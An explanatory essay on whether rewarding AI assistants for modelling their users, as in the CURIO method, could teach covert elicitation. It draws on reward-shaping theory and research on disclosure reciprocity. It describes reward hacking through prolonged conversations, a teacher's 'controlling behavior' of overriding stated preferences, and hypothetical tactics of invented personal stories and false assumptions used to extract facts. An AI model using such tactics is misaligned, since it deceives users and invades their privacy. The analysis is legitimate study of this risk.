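# Whether rewarding AI assistants for knowing their users teaches covert elicitation

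## What it means for an assistant to learn about its user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often know very little about the people they advise. The best answer to a question about exercise, debt or homework depends on who is asking, so an assistant can often help more if it knows something about the user. A *user attribute* is a fact about the user, such as their age, income, an injury or a learning style. The assistant's *user model* is its estimate of these attributes, expressed as probabilities.

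Developers can improve the user model by keeping a record of what people say. They can also train the assistant to find out more, and some researchers now do this with a *user-knowledge reward*, a training reward that rises as the user model becomes more accurate. An assistant can learn a fact about someone by asking openly, or by a method the person does not notice, such as confiding something and waiting for the person to confide in return. The question is whether a reward for knowing users favours the unnoticed methods, especially the exchange of confidences.

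### Why developers want to know

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) want assistants to learn about their users to give better advice. They point out that standard training scores replies the same way for all users, which amounts to training for an average person. Earlier personalization methods need a profile or history, which new users don't have. They propose an assistant that learns about the user during the conversation, mainly for teaching and health care.

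Most large commercial assistants now have a memory that can carry what they learn in one conversation into the next, and the user seldom decides what goes into it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. By their count, 28% of the entries held personal data as European law defines it, and 52% held psychological information, such as a fear of failure. A language model classified the entries and agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time, so the 28% figure is rough.

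Users also cannot easily check what an assistant has stored about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial assistants the details of invented people in the summer of 2026, then questioned the assistants about them. On average, the memory visible to users listed about 20% fewer attributes than the assistants had stored. All five could still produce some of the facts after the researchers deleted them.

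Assistants receive much of this information without trying to get it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), again using a language model to sort messages, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found explicit personal health information in 21% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, and noted that people regularly gave their age, gender and occupation to put a health or fitness question in context. Often the task calls for such facts. In the donated logs behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), personal data appeared in 51% of conversations about health and in more than half of those about job searches and drafting emails.

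People sound more guarded in surveys than in chat logs. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen) surveyed 267 American chatbot users and found that they were generally not very comfortable sharing personal data. In a survey of 422 people, summarized in *PrivacySIM* (2026), respondents rarely reported sharing most kinds of personal data with chatbots, though many did share facts about their work and education. Surveys and logs cover different people and count different things, so they need not conflict. Someone who types "my knee has hurt since the accident" may also think of this as asking about a knee rather than sharing personal data. If so, a person's general reluctance to share offers little protection during a particular conversation.

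### What the information is worth

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) promotes the ads to marketers partly on the grounds that users explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face." A shop has to guess these things from clicks.

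OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* help page says that past chats and memory can help choose an ad if the user has turned on personalization. It also says that advertisers do not receive the chats, that ads do not influence answers, and that no ads appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. If this is accurate, OpenAI has separated the assistant from the system that sells ads. A more complete model of the user is still more valuable for selling ads, however the assistant uses it.

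Some conversation data also leaves chatbot sites less deliberately, through the same trackers that shops and news sites use. These are small scripts from outside companies that report which page a visitor is on. They also send the page's title, which on a chatbot's site is often a summary of what the user has just asked.

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen of the chatbots shared some information with an outside company, and 15 shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Three sent readable text from both sides of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets a site's owner replay a visit. Some of the chatbots offer private modes, and in those modes neither content nor identity reached an outside company.

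In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) ran longer sessions on 42 sites in May, including chatbots for health, law and education. They found 21 sites sending conversation titles to trackers and nine sending the user's exact words. Names were often attached. Thirteen of the general-purpose chatbots leaked a title or a prompt; 11 of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and in eight cases the same company received both. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address in the same request to Meta and ByteDance. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers in question before a second round of tests.

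In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues found that six of nine websites and three of eight Android apps leaked conversation URLs, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies.

These numbers need care because a conversation's address reveals its content only if strangers can open the link. The blogger ndurner made this complaint in *LeakyLM* about an earlier report from the institute behind the app study, which conceded that it had no evidence of trackers reading conversations. The leaks also look like a by-product of ordinary web analytics. None of the three groups reports an assistant trying to draw out a fact in order to pass it on. Companies do have a commercial motive for knowing users, but so far the evidence for it comes from how they handle what people volunteer.

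### A fitness assistant and five ways to learn a fact

Wan and colleagues built a practice task that serves as a running example here. A fitness assistant talks to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user, and must recommend a form of exercise. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, including pets and political views, but only five affect the recommendation: injury (which here includes being 55 or older), preference for indoors or outdoors, sociability, income and motivation. Fixed rules map those five attributes to one of eight recommendations.

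Suppose that the user has a bad knee. Before the user says anything, the program that tracks the user model uses default guesses, including a 25% chance of an injury and a 40% chance that the person likes the outdoors. Multiplying these through the rules gives all eight recommendations some probability, with jogging or hiking highest at 18% and yoga or tai chi at home at 15%. When the user mentions the knee, six of the recommendations drop to zero, yoga or tai chi rises to 60%, and walking in parks rises to 40%. Once the user also says whether they prefer indoors or outdoors, only one recommendation remains.

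Income never changes any of these numbers. The *value of information* is how much knowing a fact improves the help the user receives. For the user with the bad knee, it is high for the injury and zero for income, even though a seller of exercise equipment would like to know the user's income. Income does matter for some other users. Under the same rules, an uninjured person who prefers the indoors and has little money gets a gym discount.

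The assistant can learn a fact through *inference*, by working it out from what the user has already said, or through *elicitation*, by acting so that the user reveals something not yet said. Successful elicitation leads to *self-disclosure*, in which the user tells another party something personal. Here are five moves open to the fitness assistant.

An assistant can ask a question and give the reason, as in "Do you have any injuries? Some exercises could make a bad knee worse." The user sees what the assistant wants to know and why, and can judge whether better help is worth sharing the information. It is hard to ask an injured user about their income this way, because there is no good reason to give.

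An assistant can learn about its user by asking a question without explaining why. For example, a scripted agent that Wan and colleagues wrote for the task asks, "Are you comfortable with your finances?", though only of uninjured users who prefer the indoors. The user still knows they are being asked for information and can decline to answer.

An assistant can tell an invented personal story, such as "Money got so tight for me last winter that I had to give up my gym membership." The story contains no question for the user to decline, but people tend to respond to a personal disclosure with one of similar depth, a habit psychologists call disclosure reciprocity.

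An assistant can learn about its user by stating a false assumption, such as "I'll plan this around a personal trainer, since cost isn't an issue for you." A user who is worried about cost will probably say so, and may well think they have just corrected a mistake.

An assistant can also infer a fact about its user without saying so. Suppose the user mentioned earlier that the stairs at their second job are hard to climb after a night shift. The assistant replies, "Here's a routine that needs no equipment and is easy on the knees," having updated its estimates of whether the user is injured and how much they earn. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that real people often reveal their sex, age or education in passing, through a pronoun, a family role or a detail about work. Simulated patients did so much less, so studies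 that use simulated users may understate how much people reveal. Language models can use such clues. Gumusel and colleagues cite work by Robin Staab and others in which models inferred location, income and gender from text.

*Covert elicitation* is elicitation that hides its purpose or method from the user. The invented story and the false assumption are clearly covert, and the question asked with its reason is clearly not. The bare question falls somewhere in between, depending on why the assistant wants the answer. Silent inference is also invisible to the user, but it draws out no new information, so it raises a separate privacy problem. Deciding whether a covert move is also manipulative takes further argument.

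### What a reward does to behaviour

All five moves can leave the user model in the same state. If the assistant ends up giving a high probability to the user's true income, a reward based only on the user model will be the same whether the assistant asked, guessed or made up a story.

That matters because of how reinforcement learning works. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its replies vary across many thousands of practice conversations. A program scores each conversation, or each turn. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings so that replies with above-average scores become a little more likely in similar situations and replies with below-average scores become a little less likely. The process then repeats with the adjusted model.

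Suppose open questions get four in ten users to reveal their income, and invented stories get six in ten. Stories then receive more reward on average, so each round of training makes them more common. This can happen without anyone intending or foreseeing it, because training uses the reward the developer specified and has no record of what the developer had in mind. But the model must already produce a story now and then, and stories must in fact receive more reward than the alternatives. Neither is certain.

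Wan and colleagues saw a mild case of the same thing. In a teaching task, one version of their reward scored the assistant at every turn on the accuracy of its user model. Conversations grew longer during training and their quality suffered. Every extra turn brought another reward, although the researchers had not set out to make the assistant talk more.

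## How a reward for knowing the user works

One choice in the reward formula caused the extra turns in the teaching task. Wan and colleagues tried several formulas, and the trained assistants behaved differently under each. They call the method CURIO, short for Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective. In reinforcement learning, an *intrinsic* reward is for finding things out, and an *extrinsic* reward is for doing the task well.

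Developers often grade a practice conversation only once, at the end. Wan and colleagues see two problems with this. A single grade makes it hard to tell which turns contributed to it, so an assistant that asked a useful question early may never learn that the question helped. And if most practice users are alike, an assistant can score well by treating everyone as the typical user. CURIO keeps the final grade and adds a bonus after each turn for progress in identifying the user.

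### The training loop

In CURIO, each user has a *type* that stays the same throughout a conversation and that the assistant cannot see. Users of different types reply differently and want different things. In the teaching task, one type of student prefers stories and the other prefers hands-on work. In the fitness task, a user's type is whichever of eight forms of exercise suits them best.

The assistant talks to a simulated user, and a reward model grades the finished conversation. After each reply from the user, a classifier reads the conversation so far and gives every user type a probability. This set of probabilities, called the *belief*, serves as the user model. Only the assistant changes during training.

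The user model therefore sits outside the assistant, so CURIO rewards elicitation much more than inference. Suppose a user mentions a second job and the assistant silently concludes that money is tight. The classifier receives the same remark, but the assistant's conclusion doesn't change the classifier's estimate. To earn a larger bonus, the assistant has to bring something new into the conversation, normally by getting the user to say more.

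Scoring the belief for accuracy also requires knowing the user's true type. In simulation, the researchers know it because they wrote the user's profile. Nobody has that information for a real person, so a company that wanted to train on live conversations would need a substitute.

### From a belief to a bonus

Let p be the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's true type before a turn, and p′ the probability after it. K is the number of types, so a blind guess assigns each type a probability of 1/K. H is the *entropy* of the classifier's probabilities before the turn, which measures how spread out they are. It is zero when one type has all the probability and log K when all types are equally likely. H′ is the entropy after the turn. γ is a discount factor, which Wan and colleagues set at 0.95, so a reward one turn later counts for 5% less.

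A bonus can measure accuracy, the logarithm of accuracy, or certainty (low entropy). Each has a *differenced* form, which compares the belief after a turn with the belief before it, and an undifferenced form, which compares the current belief with a blind guess.

| Measure | Differenced | Undifferenced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | γp′ − p | p′ − 1/K |
| Log-accuracy | γ log p′ − log p | log p′ − log(1/K) |
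| Entropy | H − γH′ | log K − H′ |

For a student who prefers stories, the classifier might assign the true type a probability of 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after one exchange, and 0.9 after two or more. Ignoring the discount, the differenced accuracy bonus is 0.2 for each of the first two exchanges and zero after that. The undifferenced bonus is 0.2 for the first exchange and 0.4 for each later one, even if the student reveals nothing more. Over ten exchanges, the differenced bonus totals 0.4 and the undifferenced bonus totals 3.8. The undifferenced formula lengthened the conversations in the teaching task.

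The undifferenced bonus also depends on when the assistant learns something. If the classifier reaches 0.9 on the first turn instead of the fifth, the assistant receives the full 0.4 on four more turns. This rewards the assistant for getting personal facts early, before the user has had much chance to judge whether it deserves them.

Subtracting a different constant would reverse the preference for long conversations. If the formula were p′ − 1, a turn with p′ = 0.9 would score −0.1, and the assistant would do better to finish quickly. Adding the same amount to every turn's reward changes which behavior scores best whenever the assistant can influence the number of turns.

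Log-accuracy differs from accuracy mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. For the student who prefers stories, the differenced log-accuracy bonuses are 0.34 and 0.25 (using natural logarithms), a total of 0.59. If the classifier's probability for the true type had instead fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, the accuracy bonus would have been −0.4 and the log-accuracy bonus −1.61. The log-accuracy penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

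The entropy bonus does not use the true type. If the classifier's probability for the true type rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the bonuses are 0.08 and 0.29. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, the bonuses are the same, even though the classifier is now 90% sure of the wrong type. This would matter little with a well-calibrated classifier, one whose 90% guesses are right 90% of the time, because the log-accuracy and entropy bonuses would then be equal on average. They differ when something misleads the classifier, which the assistant could do because it writes half of what the classifier reads.

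### Why the method of learning drops out

Adding up the differenced accuracy bonuses over a conversation of n turns, again without the discount, gives

(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀

Every belief between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and the total depends only on the classifier's first and last beliefs. With the discount, the total is γⁿpₙ − p₀, which also depends on the number of turns. For the student above, the total after two turns is 0.31 instead of 0.4, and each idle turn after that adds a small negative bonus.

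The fitness assistant's user has a bad knee and prefers the indoors, and their true type is yoga or tai chi at home. The classifier gives that type a probability of 15% at first, 60% after the user mentions the knee, and 100% after they mention preferring the indoors, so the undiscounted bonuses are 0.45 and 0.40. The bonuses would be the same whether the assistant drew out the two facts with an open question or an invented story.

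The extrinsic reward could make up for this, but in the fitness task it does not, because it depends only on whether the final recommendation matches the user's type. In the teaching task, a reward model grades the whole conversation and could penalize a teacher for lying or prying, but only if it has learned to do so.

### Does the bonus change the best behavior?

An older mathematical result seems to limit the damage a differenced bonus can do. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long added extra rewards to guide a learner toward a goal, a practice known as *reward shaping*, and the learners have often exploited them. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) recounts that when early experimenters rewarded a learner for reaching a promising area, it could collect more reward by leaving and coming back again and again.

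Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the *potential*, to each situation. Each time the learner moves from situation s to situation s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a situation with a higher potential then adds to the reward, and leaving it subtracts a matching amount. They proved that this addition does not change the best *policy*, the rule for what to do in each situation. They also proved that any other addition, beyond rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the task.

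Only the differenced bonuses have this form. Their potential is p for accuracy, log p for log-accuracy, and −H for entropy. Wan and colleagues rely on Eck and colleagues' 2013 extension of the theorem to learners that act on beliefs because they cannot see the full situation. They suggest that a differenced bonus may only make a good policy easier to learn. If so, it could not make prying the best policy for an assistant whose original reward gave it no reason to pry.

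The problem is that conversations end. Grześ showed that a learner that stops after n steps receives a total of the original reward plus γⁿΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation). The starting potential is the same whatever the learner does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The final potential depends on what the learner did, so it acts as a bonus for ending in a situation with a high potential. In CURIO, that is a situation in which the classifier can predict the user's traits well.

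Grześ illustrates this with a learner that can finish in one of two places. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the learner does better finishing in the place with no reward. Grześ also notes that the proof by Eck and colleagues holds only as the number of steps approaches infinity, when the discount shrinks the final term to zero.

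Wan and colleagues capped conversations at ten turns in one task and six in the other. At a discount factor of 0.95, about 60% of the final potential remains after ten turns and 74% after six. Applied as written, the formulas therefore leave a substantial bonus.

Suppose a teacher could give the same student either of two lessons, both starting with the classifier's belief at 0.5. The first earns 0.8 on the original reward and leaves the belief at 0.6. The second earns only 0.7, because the teacher spends more of it asking about the student, but leaves the belief at 0.9. Adding the differenced bonus (without a discount, for simplicity) brings the first lesson's total to 0.9 and the second's to 1.1, so the worse lesson gets the higher reward.

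Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero when the learner stops. Each informative turn still brings an immediate bonus, but the final step subtracts the accumulated potential. Both lessons then lose the starting potential of 0.5, which leaves totals of 0.3 and 0.2, so the better lesson again scores higher. A training program can do this by treating the end of the conversation as one more step.

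*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert curiosity-type rewards into a potential-based form that leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In tests on two small grid-world games, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, the conversion stopped a learner from settling on an inferior policy and could speed up training. These games provide little evidence of how well it would work for a language model talking to a person.

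Even with a perfect correction, the theorem covers only the best possible policy, which training a language model on a limited number of conversations rarely finds. A bonus is meant to change which policy training reaches, and it can change that a lot without changing which policy is best. Shaping also preserves whatever the original reward favors. If that reward depends only on a correct recommendation, as in the fitness task, the best policy may already include a made-up story, and shaping will not remove it.

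For the fitness task, I would not make too much of the leftover bonus itself, since an assistant that knows the user's type can give the right recommendation and

 earn the extrinsic reward as well. The two come apart in tasks where knowing more about the user hardly improves the help.

### What training did to the fitness assistant

Before reinforcement learning, the fitness assistant recommended the right form of exercise to 54% of simulated users. Picking one of the eight at random would have been right about 12.5% of the time. Training with only the extrinsic reward raised the figure to 68.5%. With the best version of CURIO's bonus, Wan and colleagues reached 87.5%.

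The researchers' explanation is that the assistant without the bonus memorized links between superficial details of the practice users and the recommendations that had worked for them, and those links failed with new users. The assistants with the bonus had learned to ask questions that distinguish one kind of user from another, which helps with new users too. They also asked fewer irrelevant questions.

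This is good evidence that a bonus for knowing the user can produce better advice, at least when a language model plays the user. It also bears on the shaping theorem, because the two kinds of training would have had about the same success rate if both had found the best policy for the original reward. The gap of 19 percentage points comes from differences between the policies they found.

### Better personalization, mixed quality

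The teaching task uses Education Dialogue, a dataset Shani and colleagues released in 2024, in which a language model teaches a topic to a simulated student. Personalization is only part of this task. Wan and colleagues evaluated the trained teachers by having Google's Gemini compare pairs of conversations, one from a CURIO teacher and one from a teacher trained without the bonus. Gemini judged which teacher had adapted better to the student's true preference and, separately, which conversation was better overall.

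In the July 2025 version of the paper, Wan and colleagues report that the teacher with the differenced accuracy bonus won 57.28% of the comparisons on personalization, where 50% would be a tie. Differenced log-accuracy won 75.95%, and undifferenced accuracy won 92.09%. The April version reported 75.25%, 63% and 74%. All of these figures favor CURIO, but the changes between versions make the size of its advantage less certain than the two decimal places imply.

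The formula with the highest win rate is also the one that gives the teacher an incentive to prolong the conversation. This may partly explain its success, since a longer conversation gives the teacher more chances to show that the lesson suits the student. The differenced bonuses harmed overall quality less than the undifferenced ones did, and only differenced log-accuracy produced higher quality than training without a bonus. The published version's abstract describes the method as "maintaining conversation quality", which is true of log-accuracy but not of every bonus.

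### Controlling behavior

The entropy bonus failed differently. Teachers trained with it did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a student says they prefer stories, and the teacher insists on a hands-on lesson anyway. The researchers call this "controlling behavior". They think the teacher was trying to make the classifier confident that the student belonged to one particular type, whatever the student actually preferred.

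This explanation is plausible because the formula rewards a confident wrong belief as much as a confident right one. A teacher who always steers the conversation toward hands-on work can therefore make the classifier certain without learning anything about the student. With an accuracy bonus, the same teacher would lose points with every student who prefers stories. Wan and colleagues recommend the accuracy-based versions for this reason.

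Controlling behavior is close to the opposite of covert elicitation, because the teacher overrides what the student has revealed instead of drawing out more. But it shows that training can produce ways of influencing the user model that the researchers did not intend. It also makes the lack of an answer key for real users a more serious problem. A company without a key might be tempted to reward certainty, which doesn't require one, but rewarding certainty produced the controlling behavior here.

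Rewarding accuracy also has weaknesses. An assistant could raise the classifier's confidence and earn a bonus by repeating what the user has just said ("Since you're someone who learns through stories..."), even though no one has learned anything new.

The teacher trained without any bonus also found a shortcut. Its reward model ignored the student's type, and the teacher settled on a style called "role-playing video", which scored well even though it was not one of the students' real learning styles. So a teacher can learn shortcuts from a reward that ignores differences between users, as well as from a reward for knowing the user.

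### What the classifier has to predict

In the fitness experiment, Wan and colleagues based the reward on a classifier that predicts only the best form of exercise, which depends on five of the user's 20 attributes. The results therefore don't show what happens when developers reward an assistant for learning everything about its user.

Learning a user's income earns a bonus only where income can change the recommendation, and learning about pets or political views never does. In this task, the assistant is rewarded roughly for learning what it needs to know, which is consistent with the finding that trained assistants asked fewer irrelevant questions. The teaching task is even narrower because it has only one preference, with two possible values.

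If the classifier had to predict the whole profile instead, the assistant could earn a bonus for learning about any of the 20 attributes, including the 15 that have no effect on the recommendation. It would have a reason to find out the income of the user with the bad knee, and every user's political views. The formulas would stay the same and only the list of types would change. A developer could make that change without thinking of it as a decision about privacy.

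Even with a narrow target, an assistant may ask broad questions. In the practice task, fixed rules connect attributes to recommendations, but a classifier trained on real people would pick up correlations. If people in certain neighborhoods tended to join gyms, a home address would help predict the best form of exercise, and the assistant would earn a bonus for asking for it. Rewarding the value of information directly might avoid this, but it has its own problems.

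### Training on the whole profile

Some other researchers aim at the whole profile. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask people about their taste in films. They had a language model write complete profiles from users' film ratings, then removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general. For each piece, a larger model wrote a question that would recover it, such as whether the user is interested in animated musical dramas.

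They then trained the smaller model on these steps in reverse. Given a partial profile, it learned to ask the question that would restore the next piece, starting with broad topics like genre and moving on to favorite directors. The stated aim was to reconstruct the complete profile, and the model did this better after training.

This target is broader than the one in CURIO, but the training method is less likely to produce unexpected behavior. The model learns by imitating written questions, all of them open, whereas CURIO uses reinforcement learning, which can produce tactics that nobody wrote down. The risk of covert elicitation therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as how much of the user's profile it is trained to learn.

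*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train PersonalAgent, a system that carries a profile of the user from one conversation to the next. The profile has 11 main categories and over 300 subcategories. After each turn, PersonalAgent outputs what it has inferred about the user. A judge model compares this with the correct answer and checks that it is complete, informative, consistent and free of invented details.

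However, PersonalAgent earns this reward by reading existing conversations. Its inferences don't change what the user says next, so it would earn nothing for drawing someone out. Its reward is for inference, whereas CURIO's is mostly for elicitation. On a standard set of conversations, the reward raised inference accuracy from 70.8% for the original model to 87.5%.

A separate training step teaches PersonalAgent to ask questions. Zhang and colleagues assembled 3,820 conversations that lacked the information needed to answer the user's request, and trained the model on explanations of what was missing. When a request comes in, the model looks for relevant preferences in the stored profile and asks the user only if it finds none. Accuracy on these harder cases rose from 34.7% to 68.4%. A system can thus keep a very broad record of its user while limiting its questions to the current request.

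Success can also depend only on whether the answer suits the user, with no score for the user model. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test. A simulated user with up to three unstated preferences makes a request, such as one for restaurants in Mumbai. The assistant can ask one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and succeeds once a judge model finds that its answer satisfies all the preferences. The test also includes 20 Questions and summarizing texts to a user's taste.

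Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences. The four assistants were small models, now well out of date, so the low end is weak evidence about current systems, but the conversations are still instructive. In the Mumbai example, the user avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini discovered this with its third question, about dietary restrictions, after asking about cuisine and then the kind of restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B spent its early questions on regional dishes and festivals and took five questions to find out.

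Both models learned about their simulated users by asking openly. These users, played by GPT-4o, answered every question briefly and truthfully, so an assistant had nothing to gain from a less direct approach.

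## Why one confidence draws another, from people and from machines

Real people skip questions, give vague answers and keep things to themselves more often than those simulated users do, so an assistant rewarded for knowing them might do better with an indirect approach. The best-studied one is to confide something first, since people tend to confide something in return, a habit known as disclosure reciprocity. The psychologist Sidney Jourard described it in the late 1950s, and researchers have observed it many times since, mostly between strangers.

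Researchers disagree about why one confidence draws another. The reason matters for AI assistants because the explanations predict different responses to a confidence that is false or comes from a machine.

### Why people answer in kind

Suppose the fitness assistant tells its invented story about giving up a gym membership when money got tight, and the user replies that they are behind on the rent.

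The user may feel indebted. In 1960 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner argued that nearly every society has a norm of reciprocity, under which people should help those who have helped them. A confidence can work like a gift, because the speaker gives up some privacy and takes a risk. An invented story would create a sense of debt for as long as the user believed it. A program has no privacy to lose, so its story should not create that sense of debt. But Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that people unthinkingly apply social rules to computers, and a user who does so might feel indebted anyway.

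Or the user may open up because they have come to like and trust the assistant. Sharing a confidence suggests that the speaker trusts the listener, and people tell more to those they like. If so, the assistant's story again has to be believable, and it works only if the user warms to the assistant. A friendly manner should then have much the same effect without any story.

A simpler explanation is imitation. People who aren't sure how personal an answer should be look for an example, and the story supplies one. The example doesn't have to be true or come from a particular source, so a sample answer printed on a form would also work.

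The user may also just be keeping up the conversation. The assistant has made money the topic, and people usually reply on topic and at a similar length. Whether the assistant's disclosure is true doesn't matter here either. But the effect should wear off when the subject changes, and a plain question about money should work at least as well as a disclosure.

People may return a confidence for several of these reasons at once. For a developer, the reasons matter because they affect whether the assistant has anything to gain by lying. If people mostly imitate the assistant or keep up the conversation, it could truthfully say that many people find gyms expensive and learn about as much as it would by inventing a personal experience. If people confide because they feel indebted to the assistant or like it, the assistant has more reason to invent one.

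### Experiments with people

Jourard's first evidence came from questionnaires about what people had told one another. In a small group of women who taught at a nursing college, those who had told a colleague a lot had usually heard a lot from her. This pattern could arise simply because close friends talk more to each other, so later researchers put strangers together and controlled what one of them said.

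In a study Zick Rubin published in 1975, experimenters in airport departure lounges described themselves to waiting travelers in a few written sentences and asked for a few in return. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that people reciprocated at the level of intimacy they received. Rubin also found that more intimate sentences kept bringing more intimate replies if the experimenter copied them from a standard text. But if the experimenter seemed to be writing for that traveler in particular, very intimate sentences made people wary and no longer had this effect.

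Imitation explains the first result well, because a copied text is little more than an example to follow. The second result seems to depend on trust, since a traveler had reason to wonder what a stranger who revealed so much wanted. An assistant that opened with a painful secret might therefore learn less about its user than one that opened with something mild.

Collins and Miller (1994), in *Self-disclosure and liking*, pooled the research on how disclosure and liking affect each other. They found that people tend to like those who disclose intimate things, that people disclose more to those they already like, and that disclosing to someone makes people like them more. These effects can reinforce one another. A user who has told the assistant about their rent may like it better and tell it more next time, even if the assistant has confided nothing. The analysis supports the liking account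 of reciprocity, but it does not show how much reciprocity would remain if people were only imitating.

*The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness* (Aron et al., 1997) introduced the best-known procedure for bringing strangers close. Two people take turns answering a list of questions that grow more personal. In the first study, pairs who did this felt closer afterwards than pairs who had worked through comparable small talk. Aron and colleagues then tested whether it helped to match partners so that they would not disagree on important attitudes, lead them to expect that they would like each other, or tell them that getting close was the goal. None of these had a significant effect, although the studies were large enough to detect one.

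People who knew that the exercise was meant to bring them close ended up about as close as people who did not know, so mutual disclosure did not depend on hiding its purpose. But the exercise differed from covert elicitation, because both partners had agreed to take part and neither was trying to get information out of the other.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Fast Tracking Intimacy* notes that more than a third of the pairs talked or spent time together after the study. But Aron and colleagues thought the procedure was unlikely to produce loyalty, dependence or commitment.

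Because the instructions tell both partners to answer, this procedure shows how mutual disclosure affects people. It does not show that one person's disclosure causes the other's. *Taking turns* (Sprecher, Treger and colleagues, 2013) has the same limitation. It compared pairs of strangers who took turns disclosing with pairs in which one person disclosed and the other listened. The pairs who took turns liked each other more.

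*The benefits of turn-taking reciprocal self-disclosure in get-acquainted interactions* (Sprecher and Treger, 2015) reports a later experiment in which everyone had a chance to speak. Some pairs took turns disclosing throughout two conversations. In the other pairs, one partner disclosed in the first conversation and the other in the second. The pairs who took turns still reported more attraction, especially after the first conversation. An assistant that only asks questions resembles the partner who only listens. It may learn a lot in one conversation, but the user has less reason to grow fond of it and come back.

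The order of topics also seems to matter. In *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure* (2021), Sprecher compared Aron's graded questions with small talk and with disclosure in no set order. According to Kwok and colleagues, neither alternative had the same effect as the graded questions.

Most conversations with AI assistants take place in writing, which may strengthen reciprocity. In *From Perception to Behavior*, Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2013) had people talk with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers and who made either intimate or bland disclosures. Those who talked by text found the disclosures more intimate, and disclosed more intimate things in return, than those who talked face to face. Without a face or voice to judge by, they may have given the words more weight. *Trusting strangers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024)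 connects reciprocal disclosure between strangers online with trust, through liking.

Professional relationships show a similar pattern. *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found that people rated themselves more likely to disclose to counselors who had disclosed something first.

### Early experiments with machines

In 2000 Youngme Moon published experiments in which a computer interviewed people through on-screen text. Some people got only the questions. For others, the computer first mentioned something about itself, for example that its users rarely needed its full speed, and then asked about their biggest disappointment in life. People disclosed more after such remarks. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) lists this result among the first evidence of reciprocity toward computers.

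Moon's computer described itself as a computer, so reciprocity does not always require a machine to pretend it has a human life. It is hard to see why anyone would owe a machine something for mentioning its processor, so imitation and the unthinking habit that Reeves and Nass described both fit this result better than obligation does.

An experiment that Annabell Ho and colleagues published in 2018 often appears beside Moon's, but it examined the effects of opening up to a machine and provides little evidence about what makes people do it. Participants discussed either facts or feelings with a partner they believed to be a chatbot or a person. According to Kwok and colleagues' summary, disclosing to a chatbot had emotional and relational effects comparable to those of disclosing to a person.

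*Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) fully describes the longest test of a confiding chatbot, which was first reported in 2020. For three weeks, 47 students talked to a chatbot for about seven to ten minutes a day. It asked all of them about their moods and day. Every other day it also asked two sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had abused them or how they would prefer to die. They could skip any question without penalty.

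Two of the three groups also made small talk with the chatbot, which revealed either a little or a lot about its supposed experiences, thoughts and feelings. Lee told the students that the chatbot was modeled on a human counselor's background. The chatbot revealed nothing about itself to any group during the sensitive questions, so any effect had to carry over from the small talk.

The students who had heard the most from the chatbot wrote the longest answers to the sensitive questions, followed by those who had heard a little, and then the control group. All of these differences were statistically significant. Both small-talk groups also revealed more about their feelings than the control group. The groups were similar at first and began to differ after about a week, which suggests that the students were responding to more than a single conversation.

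The groups did not differ significantly in how much factual information they gave. Human raters scored the depth of that information at an average of 1.42 in the control group, 1.56 in the low-disclosure group and 1.65 in the high-disclosure group. A user-knowledge reward would depend mostly on facts if its target were something like injuries and income. Having the chatbot confide in users would raise the reward more if the target were their fears or moods.

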